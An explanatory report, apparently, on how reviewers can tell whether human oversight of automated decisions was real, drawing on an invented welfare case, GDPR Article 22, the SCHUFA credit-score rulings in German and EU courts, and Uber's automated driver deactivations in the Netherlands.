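# Whether a human could refuse an AI-driven action, and how a reviewer can tell

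## The questions a reviewer asks and the terms needed to answer them

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and intervene when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by these two activities and includes correcting an output, halting a process and escalating a decision among interventions. Lenders, employers, welfare offices, hospitals and armies all rely on some version of it, and the law sometimes requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. After a harmful outcome, a judge, regulator or auditor may have to find out whether the oversight was real. This reviewer has to judge whether someone could have refused the AI-driven action, even though no one did.

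In an invented case, a city welfare office runs a model every Monday night that scores claimants for undeclared income. On Tuesday a clerk opens her queue and finds a man with a score of 87 out of 100. Her screen shows his name, the score and two buttons, "Confirm" and "Return". After nine seconds she clicks "Confirm". On Thursday at noon the office sends its bank the month's payment list without his name. On Friday no money arrives and his rent payment bounces. The office writes to him that an officer has reviewed his case and found undeclared income.

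A reviewer has four questions to put to this case:

1. Could anyone have stopped the process?
2. Could anyone have refused the suspension itself?
3. Can someone outside the office confirm either answer, from records or by a test?
4. Was the score advice that the clerk weighed, or was it the reason for the suspension?

The record of the click answers none of them.

### Stopping a process and refusing its last step

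The *final action* is the step that takes effect on a person or the world, here the payment that fails to arrive on Friday. Refusing it means keeping this man on the payment list. Stopping the process means, for example, cancelling the Monday run or holding back the whole list. Different people often hold these two powers. The clerk can return one case but cannot switch off a model that has flagged three thousand others. The head of IT can hold back the list, which would leave every claimant in the city without money, but has no say over any single claim.

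Stopping can also fail to prevent the final action. Suppose the software treats a flag as confirmed if nobody answers it within 48 hours. Then a clerk who walks away from her desk hasn't refused anything, and neither has a technician who freezes her screen, because the suspension goes through by default. So the reviewer needs to know what happens when nobody acts.

Both powers expire at the *last reversible point*, the latest moment at which stopping the process would still have prevented or fully undone the final action. In the example that moment is Thursday noon and not the click on Tuesday. A supervisor with access to the payment list had two more days to put the man back on it, so the clerk may not be the only person whose powers matter. After Thursday noon the office can only repair. It can pay the arrears a week later, but the rent has still bounced. (The point moves with the choice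 of final action. For a reviewer who asks about an eviction two months later, it lies much further on, so the final action has to be fixed first.)

Much of what organisations call oversight happens after this point or does not concern the individual case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts or overrides an individual output before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. If the office retrains its model in the autumn, that may help the next claimant, but it is not evidence that anyone could have refused in March.

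### Five conditions of an effective refusal

A refusal was *effective*, in the sense used from here on, if a named person had the authority, information, time and means to make it, at a bearable cost, before the last reversible point. In the welfare office each condition could fail separately:

- Authority fails if the rules let the clerk return a case only for a clerical slip, such as a misspelt name, so that disagreement with the score is not a permitted ground.
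- Information fails if she sees the score but not the bank entries behind it. It fails too if she sees the entries and nobody has trained her to read them.
- Time fails if she has 400 cases to clear in an eight-hour day, a little over a minute each, and reading a set of bank statements takes ten.
- Means fail if "Return" sends the case to a mailbox that nobody opens before Thursday.
- Cost becomes unbearable if her manager counts every return against her targets and does not renew the contracts of clerks who miss them.

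One person must meet all the conditions. If only the supervisor may overrule a score and only the clerk sees the file, nobody could have refused, even though the office can truthfully claim that its staff meet every condition between them.

Others have drawn up similar lists. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. It is a perspective paper and does not estimate how common such arrangements are. Gaube and colleagues give two requirements, that the overseer understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough causal influence to carry the action out. They warn that people without this influence are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

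### Present, able to refuse, deciding

"A human was in the loop" can mean three different things. The first is that the clerk was present, which the log of her click proves. The second is that she could have refused, which takes evidence on all five conditions. The third and most demanding is that she did decide, meaning that she weighed the case and her judgement settled it. An organisation that offers the click log as proof that she decided has shown only that she was present. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point about records in general, that a logged review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful course of events. *Nominal oversight* is a human step that exists on paper but could not, or in practice did not, change outcomes.

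Whether a clerk could have refused and whether she decided are separate questions. A clerk with an hour to spare, the full file and a working "Return" button could refuse a suspension, but she may click "Confirm" without deciding anything, out of habit or from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Another clerk may read everything, conclude that the suspension is right and click "Confirm" without knowing that "Return" is broken. She made up her mind, but the suspension would have gone ahead whatever she thought. Whether that counts as deciding depends partly on how the word is defined, but the problem for the claimant is that he would not have been helped even if she had spotted a mistake.

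Approval figures alone don't settle this either. If clerks confirm nearly every flag, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality, and Kasneci and Kasneci caution against conflating the two. A reviewer wants *verifiable refusal*, an effective refusal that someone outside the process can confirm. Old cases might provide this if the records show that a clerk returned them and that the payments then went out. Or an auditor could ask a clerk to press "Return" on a dummy claimant and check whether the name reappears on Thursday's list.

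### Causes and stated reasons

The office's letter gave undeclared income as the reason and left out the score. A stated reason is what an organisation writes down to justify an outcome, whereas a cause is something without which the outcome would have been different. The score probably caused this suspension, since the clerk clicked after nine seconds and had nothing else on her screen, but the claimant could not tell from the letter that a model was involved.

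The opposite mismatch can also occur. Suppose an employer had sent in a payroll record on Monday morning, the clerk had already marked the claim for suspension, and the letter template inserts the risk score automatically. The letter would then list the score as a reason, although it had no effect on the decision.

A third variant is less clear-cut. The flag prompts the clerk to open the file, she finds the payroll record there, and she suspends the benefit because of the wage it documents. Without the flag nobody would have looked, so the score is one of the causes. But the payroll record would have carried the suspension without any help. The term *final rationale* is for the ground on which the final action in fact rests, and an AI output becomes the final rationale when the other grounds would not have carried the decision. An output that a decision-maker weighs with other grounds and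 could set aside is *advisory*. By that standard the score in this variant was advisory, even though it set everything in motion. (The claimant may still have a grievance, for instance if the model only ever sends clerks to the files of one neighbourhood. That is a complaint about who gets checked, and it needs different evidence.)

To apply the test, a reviewer asks whether the same office would have suspended the benefit on the remaining evidence, without the score. If claimants with the same bank entries but no flag kept their money, the score probably caused the suspension. The clerk's recollection is weaker evidence, because she may sincerely remember reasons that she found only afterwards.

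### Article 22 of the GDPR

Several of the legal cases depend on Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 22(1) gives a person a right not to face a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing, of which profiling is one form, if the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

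Under Article 22(2), the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. For contract and consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller (the organisation responsible for the data processing) to offer at least "human intervention", a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision. Under Article 22(4), decisions made under any of these exceptions cannot be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

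Article 22 leaves room for a human at two points. If a person takes a real part before the decision is made, the article doesn't apply, because the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation. Human intervention under Article 22(3) comes after an automated decision, and possibly after the last reversible point, so the person who intervenes may correct the outcome without ever having been able to refuse it.

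Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely", which the GDPR does not define. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in guidance that a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" (quoted by the campaign group Privacy International, 2017). It thus rejected a literal reading, under which a single click by a clerk would be enough to avoid the rule. The Working Party distinguished a person who decides on a loan after consulting an automated profile from an algorithm that decides and notifies the applicant without meaningful human input. If someone routinely applies automated profiles with no actual influence on the result, the Working Party still considers the decision solely automated. For human involvement to count, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should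 consider all the relevant data.

Lawyers call this *meaningful human involvement*. The Working Party's wording covers authority and information fairly well but does not mention time or the consequences of saying no. The guidance does not bind courts, but the welfare office would have trouble under it, because the loss of a statutory benefit is a legal effect and a clerk who sees only a name and a score cannot have considered all the relevant data.

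Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the regulation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, reads the proposal as turning Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has settled its own position. The 2016 wording therefore still governs.

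### Who reviews, and what they can get hold of

Reviewers of the same welfare office cannot all obtain the same evidence. A data protection authority can order a controller to hand over information and can enter its premises. A court can usually order the parties to disclose documents and can question the clerk, but it rules on the dispute before it and seldom looks for a pattern across thousands of files. An auditor's access depends on a contract or statute. Often it is black-box access, meaning that the auditor can feed inputs to a model and observe the outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci note that this may be too little for a rigorous audit. It also cannot show whether anyone reads the "Return" mailbox. An incident investigator appointed by the company depends on the logs that the company kept and chooses to share, whereas a public accident-investigation body may have the power to demand them.

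The affected person starts with the least information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, for the data behind her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its business partners made the actual decisions. She complained to the regulator in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. That court ruled in December 2023, five years after her complaint, and a click log may no longer exist after that long.

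Two provisions of the GDPR partly help such a person. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it processed the data lawfully, so missing records are partly the controller's problem. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to learn whether automated decision-making of the kind covered by Article 22 took place and, at least in those cases, to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. But a controller that insists a human decided can also argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic, and the claimant may need that explanation to show that the human step was nominal.

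Access requests have still worked. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to disclose personal data and information about certain automated systems to drivers who had asked for it, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (netzpolitik.org, 2026). The article also reports concern, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, that the Digital Omnibus would let employers resist a request on the ground that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute.

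## Credit scores in Germany: when advice counts as the decision

A credit score is a number that a credit information agency computes from a person's financial record and sells to lenders, landlords or phone companies. The agency doesn't lend money, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. After a refusal, each can send the applicant to the other. SCHUFA, the agency in *OQ v Land Hessen*, did this when it told the woman who had been refused a loan that its business partners make the decisions.

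If SCHUFA was right that its score was only advice, the lender made any decision that Article 22 of the GDPR might cover, and SCHUFA had nothing to justify.

### The judgment of 7 December 2023

The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether computing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The CJEU split the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

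The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Automation was not in dispute, since software computes the scores. The harder question was whether the score sufficiently affects the person, because a number in a database does no harm until someone acts on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". They concluded that the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, so calculating it is itself the decision. Article 22(1) therefore applies to an agency's automated scoring where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

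The judges took the "almost all cases" finding from the Wiesbaden court and did not investigate how banks use scores. That court's question was also based on the assumption that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The ruling is therefore conditional on how the lender uses the score, and in each later dispute someone has to establish what the particular lender did.

The judges also wanted to close a gap that would have let SCHUFA and the bank avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could tell the applicant that it makes no automated decisions and so doesn't have to explain the logic behind her score. The bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't have the information. SCHUFA would also escape the limits that Article 22 places on automated decisions, although lenders act on its output.

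The CJEU described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scoring that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful, even if SCHUFA explains it, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The only German provision that might have supplied an exception was § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, because § 31 regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

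The judges looked at what usually happens after a low score, not at whether a loan officer could have lent the money anyway. An output that its producer calls advisory can therefore count as the decision even if someone at the bank had the power to ignore it.

### What "draws strongly" measures

The phrase could refer to how often a refusal follows a low score, to a cut-off below which the lender considers nothing else, or to the weight of the score among other factors. German was the language of the case, but the German wording doesn't settle which is meant. It says the contract must depend "maßgeblich" on the score, a word that can mean anything from "significantly" to "decisively".

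The readings lead to different results in a small example. Two invented lenders, Elm Bank and Oak Bank, each receive 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them from people with a score below 90 out of 100. At Elm Bank, software rejects all but ten of these applicants before a person opens the file, and the ten exceptions are long-standing customers. Oak Bank makes larger loans. Its officers work out whether an applicant can afford the instalments, and the score affects only the interest rate. Most of Oak Bank's low scorers are already paying off several loans and cannot afford another.

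An auditor takes the files of the low scorers whom each bank refused, changes the score to 97 and has the bank decide again:

| | Elm Bank | Oak Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 250 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Low scorers refused | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Of these 190, accepted with a score of 97 | 150 | 5 |

Both banks refuse 95 percent of their low scorers, so "almost all cases" describes them equally well. But the score changed the outcome for 150 people at Elm Bank and for five at Oak Bank, where a better score lowers the interest and therefore the instalment. A reviewer can therefore use a refusal rate to rule out a cut-off, since a bank that lends to half of its low scorers doesn't have one, but can't use it to establish that the score caused the refusals.

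The other 40 people at Elm Bank would have been refused the loan anyway because they earn too little, so by the test of the remaining evidence, the score was not the final rationale for refusing them. But nobody at Elm Bank had looked at their income when the software turned them down. Article 22 is about how a decision is made, so it should protect these 40 people too.

The word "insufficient" in the Wiesbaden finding raises a further difficulty, because a score is insufficient only by some standard. If that standard is the bank's own cut-off, then saying that an insufficient score leads to refusal is close to a tautology.

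The score's weight is harder to judge than a cut-off. A third lender might award up to 40 points for the score and up to 60 for income, employment and existing debts. If the pass mark is 65, an applicant who gets no points for the score fails even with all 60 of the other points. If the pass mark is 45, she can pass with 45 of those 60. The score accounts for 40 percent of the available points in both cases, but in the first it also acts as an unwritten cut-off. A reviewer therefore needs to know the pass mark to assess a lender's statement that the score is one factor among many.

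### One factor among many: TeamBank

The lender in the SCHUFA case made that argument when the case returned to Wiesbaden. According to the trade site PPC Land, the woman had applied in July 2018 for a 5,000-euro loan from TeamBank's easyCredit service. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her. TeamBank confirmed that it requests this score for every application and that the score influences its decision at several stages, but said it also considers income, debts and other factors.

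The Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025 that this reliance was enough for Article 22, whether or not other factors also affected the outcome. It based its reasoning partly on the scorecard TeamBank had developed for easyCredit, which incorporates the bank's own experience of defaults. A bank that uses a tailor-made score because the standard one is not predictive enough presumably gives it substantial weight.

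That inference is reasonable but indirect. The scorecard is good evidence that TeamBank valued the score, but weaker evidence that it would have lent to this woman if her score had been better. Rerunning her application with a higher score, as in the auditor's test above, would have tested this more directly.

The court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score and describe how changes in her data would alter it, though it may keep its formulas secret. The court obliged the Hessian data protection commissioner, who had rejected her complaint in 2020, to intervene, but did not order SCHUFA directly. The ruling came more than seven years after the bank turned her down, and the court allowed an appeal.

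Other German courts require more before they find an automated decision. The Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025*, 2025) found none where the recipient gets the score as one criterion among several and keeps real latitude to depart from it. This is close to a test of whether someone at the bank could effectively refuse to follow the score. It doesn't settle how to treat an officer who may depart from the score but never does. The CJEU's reliance on what happens in almost all cases suggests that formal latitude should not help the lender much. An officer's approval of other applicants with scores as low as the woman's would be far better evidence of latitude than a clause in the bank's manual.

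### Two decisions where no person was involved

The facts are easier to establish when a company has automated the whole process. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes an Austrian case from September 2025. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft and received a confirmation, then a rejection within about a minute. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the workflow and found no human involvement in the rejection.

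The reconstruction is stronger evidence of automation than the minute between the two messages, because someone could have clicked a button in that time. It also shows that no one could have refused, because the supplier had given no person a part in the rejection.

The authority accepted that the supplier needed its automated screening to enter into contracts with customers, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22, and reprimanded it only for poor transparency. KSV1870 could not use this exception because it had no contract with the consumer, and it had neither legal authorisation nor the consumer's explicit consent. The authority prohibited it from computing and transmitting scores about the consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer consents.

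Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros on 30 September 2025. Software had rejected credit card applications without human intervention, and the company answered questions about the reasons with boilerplate. The fine was for the poor explanations, not the automation itself. The authority did not first have to settle what role a bank employee played or how much weight an outside score carried.

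### Proving what happened inside the bank

Most applicants can't work out how a bank reached its decision. They know that it refused them, and with some effort they can find out that it requested a credit score. They can't see any cut-off in the bank's software or the pass mark of its points system, and the credit agency may not know these either.

An Austrian case shows how a claim can fail at this point. A man wanted to know the logic behind his credit score. The lower court found that a mail-order company had requested the score in April 2019, and that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. It considered this sufficient. On appeal, the credit agency's lawyers asked whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof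 (2026), agreed with the agency and annulled the ruling in June 2026. The lower court had not established whether the company had made any decision about the man, or whether the score had substantially guided it.

German courts disagreed about how much an applicant must show. The Higher Regional Court of Munich saw no basis for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant described a decision that rested substantially on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores is substantially influenced by them, but allowed the agency to rebut this (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Oak Bank also pays for its scores, though, so payment alone doesn't show whether a lender uses them as a cut-off or in an interest-rate table.

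The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, chose a different starting point on 21 October 2026, in four cases numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Four people had demanded that SCHUFA explain how it had calculated their scores. The court held that claimants must in principle prove that the score was decisive for someone's decision about a contract with them. It also gave them "considerable" relief in proving this, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision, such as the refusal of a loan, was made close to that time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA may still undermine the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), an article on a German welfare-rights website.

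Applicants can usually get the documents needed for this. SCHUFA must give them a free copy of their data, which can show which company received which score and when. The bank's letter shows the refusal and its date.

The presumption is weak evidence about causes. Elm Bank and Oak Bank both request the score shortly before they decide, so refused applicants at both banks benefit from it, and it would be wrong for nearly all of Oak Bank's low scorers. The case for the presumption is that the applicant can't see the bank's files. SCHUFA doesn't own them either, but it has a contract with the bank and can ask for them. If Oak Bank's file contained a calculation showing that the applicant couldn't afford the instalments, SCHUFA would have a good argument against the presumption. Mistakes also do fairly little harm here, since a successful claimant gets an explanation of the score and not the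 loan.

### Why the claimants lost their first victory

Despite this help, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Higher Regional Court of Dresden's rulings that went against SCHUFA. The Dresden judges had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most important criteria. As Berliner Zeitung (2026) explains, the judges had not established whether any company had made a decision about these four people that depended on a score. The presumption only links a score to a refusal, so there must first have been a refusal. The cases went back to Dresden, where the claimants may now describe the contracts they lost and reword imprecise claims.

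SCHUFA welcomed the outcome as confirming its practice on central points, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Berliner Zeitung considers this reading too narrow, because the court accepted that such claims can exist and made them easier to prove. The court also found that SCHUFA's 2023 letters, which listed scores in a table and referred the claimants to a website, would not be enough if the Dresden court finds that the claimants are entitled to an explanation.

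Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the data protection organisation noyb, said in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that consumers had no reason to be happy. He thinks the right of access gradually loses its substance if people must first show that they suffered a significant disadvantage.

He has a point about timing. Under the October rulings, someone who suspects a mistake in her score can get a copy of her data, but she can get the full explanation of how SCHUFA used it only after a contract has fallen through. By then it is usually too late to reverse the decision on that contract, though the explanation may help with her next application.

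### What the new German law changes

The new § 37a BDSG replaces § 31 from 20 November 2026. The committee text in the Bundestag, the German parliament, removes the protection of Article 22(1) where someone "creates or uses" certain probability values about a person, including those about a specific future behaviour. Germany is using the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises. The word "creates" meets the Wiesbaden court's objection that § 31 regulated only the use of scores.

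If § 37a covers a score, an agency can admit that the score was the decision without admitting that it breached the prohibition. The agency still needs safeguards, because the CJEU held that a national law of this kind must provide at least those that Article 22(3) requires for decisions based on contract or consent, including human intervention.

The law also imposes new transparency duties. Reuters reports that these do not depend on a lost loan or tenancy, which would remove the hurdle that the four claimants face in Dresden. But *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), notes that individuals will still enforce their rights through the GDPR. SCHUFA might therefore argue that the old hurdle remains for GDPR claims. It is also unclear how the law affects older scores and pending cases. In February 2026 Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's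 trade association, welcomed the draft's aim of legal certainty but said that the draft did not achieve it, and objected to an absolute ban on using address data.

SCHUFA has offered a new score since 17 March 2026 and plans to retire the old one by the end of 2028. The new score uses twelve criteria with published points, so people can calculate their own result. This makes the score easier to check, but people still can't see how a lender uses it. One man told a consumer advice centre that he had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. Even if SCHUFA explained every point, he would not know whether a particular bank refuses people below 700. One question vzbv says legislators still have to answer is how consumers can find out what effect a score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract.

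### Can the producer answer for what lenders do?

A more careful version of SCHUFA's original defence is that the agency can't tell from a score how a bank will use it. It sends the same number to Elm Bank, where it is the decision, and to Oak Bank, where it is advice. Nathan Genicot raises this problem in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). He adds the practical problem that some of the GDPR's duties to inform people apply before the agency processes their data, when it may not yet know how a recipient will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers also use scores, each in their own way.

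Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit score as a decision, regardless of what happens to it later. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee and to describe the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used. This approach would remove the uncertainty about future use. It would add little burden if applied only to explanations, even for Oak Bank's applicants, but applying it to the prohibition would go too far, because it would forbid scores that no one relies on unless an exception applied.

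An agency also knows more than the objection implies. SCHUFA gave TeamBank a score from a model made only for easyCredit, and TeamBank requested that score for every application. An agency can ask its clients whether they use a cut-off and write the answer into the contract. Only the agency can explain how it produced the score, so a duty to explain doesn't require it to answer for the lender's choices.

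A prohibition is harder to defend on this ground. In the Austrian case, the ban applied to KSV1870, the agency that had provided the score, while the supplier that had designed the automatic rejection could keep its screening. The ban covers only scores that a client uses for automated decisions, so KSV1870 now has to know how a client will use this person's score before sending it.

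## Driver dismissals, recruitment and immigration: testing the claim that a person decided

SCHUFA could say that someone else made the decision. An employer or a government department that uses a score itself doesn't have that defence, so it usually says that a member of its own staff decided. The ride-hailing company Uber argued this in Amsterdam, where four drivers had taken it to court for closing their accounts.

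### Two courts and one review team

Uber messaged each driver to say that it was deactivating their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers could no longer earn money through the app. They argued that software had made the decisions without meaningful human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber replied that software took only the first step. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, a program called ERAF used dozens of rules to search for fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team took the final step. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the program's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. The two employees had to agree, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the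 law firm De Clercq.

As Uber described it, either employee could keep a driver's account open by disagreeing, which is a strong right to refuse. The Amsterdam District Court accepted that description in 2021 and dismissed this part of the drivers' claim. The drivers had not contested the description, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The first ruling is therefore poor evidence that the team did what Uber said it did.

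The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to a different conclusion on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. The judges also lacked examples and figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a temporary block and then closed or reopened their accounts based on that conversation, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, the London barristers' chambers.

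The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The judges found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is still only indirect evidence. It shows that an employee spent time on the case and heard something the software didn't know, but not that a good answer would have saved the account, since an employee can listen and then follow the software anyway. A careful employee might also clear a driver from the trip records alone, without phoning. The file of a driver whom ERAF had flagged and the team had cleared would have been better evidence than whether an interview took place, provided that it recorded why the team disagreed with the software.

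Only Uber could produce such files. It opposed the drivers' requests for information by arguing that details of its anti-fraud process were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help people evade it. That argument might justify withholding the detection rules, but hardly the number of drivers the team had spoken to, so the judges had some reason to hold the missing figures against Uber.

### What the three drivers won

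The finding also affected the drivers' claim for information. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to learn the logic of a decision only if it was solely automated. The three drivers whose reviews were symbolic could therefore demand an explanation, but the driver who had been interviewed could not show that Uber was wrong to refuse one.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses this judgment and two related ones against Uber and its competitor Ola. According to this commentary, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights at an aggregated level, and the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The court rejected the trade-secret defence because the companies could have given partial information instead of none.

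Metikoš objects to the narrow reading of Article 15. A person may formally take the last step while an algorithm does most of the decision-making, and the person affected then has just as much interest in an explanation. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a driver must first prove, without the explanation, that the human's role was nominal.

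In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order to provide information to two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

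### Blocked first, reviewed afterwards

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The case began with a complaint by more than 170 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French authority, CNIL, summarises the outcome. The AP objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

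This goes further than the 2023 judgment, which concerned permanent closures for fraud and in which Uber did have a review team. Uber will appeal. It says in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it closed no such account permanently without human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation.

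The first of these replies can be true without answering the AP's point. When software blocks a driver on Monday and an employee unblocks him on Wednesday, the driver has lost two days of income. The employee acted in time if the final action is the permanent closure, but too late if it is the block, because the last reversible point passed before anyone had looked at the case. A later review can shorten the harm or lead to compensation, but nobody could have refused the block. Anyone who reads in a company's policy that staff review every case should ask whether they do so before or after the account is blocked.

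The dispute about permanent closures for low ratings is factual. Uber says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe on this ground in 2021, and cites the number to argue that the fine is disproportionate. The number is also small enough for someone to check every file. For each driver, Uber could produce the name of the employee who decided, the time, and what they had looked at. A policy that provides for human review is much weaker evidence, because the AP alleges that the computer sometimes acted without that review.

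The size of the fine is weak evidence of how seriously the AP took the lack of human involvement. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the AP also punished Uber for informing drivers badly, and that the AP's published summary doesn't split the sum between the two breaches. According to the AP, the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and Uber has since stopped it.

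In another case, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International summoned Uber to court in 2026 over the software that sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered which ride. The foundation alleges in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that no person intervenes in these decisions. No court has ruled on that yet. But it's hard to see how an employee could consider each ride before a driver receives the offer, so Uber may have to defend these decisions on grounds other than human review.

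### The British definition

The Amsterdam judges had to use guidance and the facts to work out what "solely" means. The UK has since defined the term in the UK GDPR, its own version of the regulation. Under Article 22A, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

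The argument is then about what "meaningful" means, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, has tried to explain. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The alternative is a person who applies the system's outcome without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate.

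These criteria overlap with the conditions of an effective refusal, but the ICO separates authority from discretion. The clerk in the invented welfare office has authority if returning a case keeps the claimant on the payment list, but almost no discretion if she may return a case only for a misspelt name. For competence, the ICO expects training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary of the draft guidance by the law firm Slaughter and May.

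The ICO's four criteria don't cover how much time a reviewer has or what happens to her if she refuses. A clerk with 400 cases a day and a manager who counts the cases she sends back could meet all four. She would still fail the second half of the ICO's question if the pressure led her to apply the scores without considering them.

Under the second half of the ICO's test, a person who could change the outcome but never thinks about whether to doesn't count as meaningfully involved. The power to refuse is not enough, because she must also have made up her mind about the case. The AP took a similar position in a draft that it opened for consultation in March 2025. PPC Land summarises the draft as requiring assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The Dutch wording is harder to check because a reviewer first has to know which cases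 the algorithm got wrong.

The ICO's guidance was also still a draft in June 2026, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and no final version appears to have followed. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May 2026 as the date the consultation closed. Employers can use the draft to predict how the ICO will judge them, but its details may change.

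### Involvement and intervention

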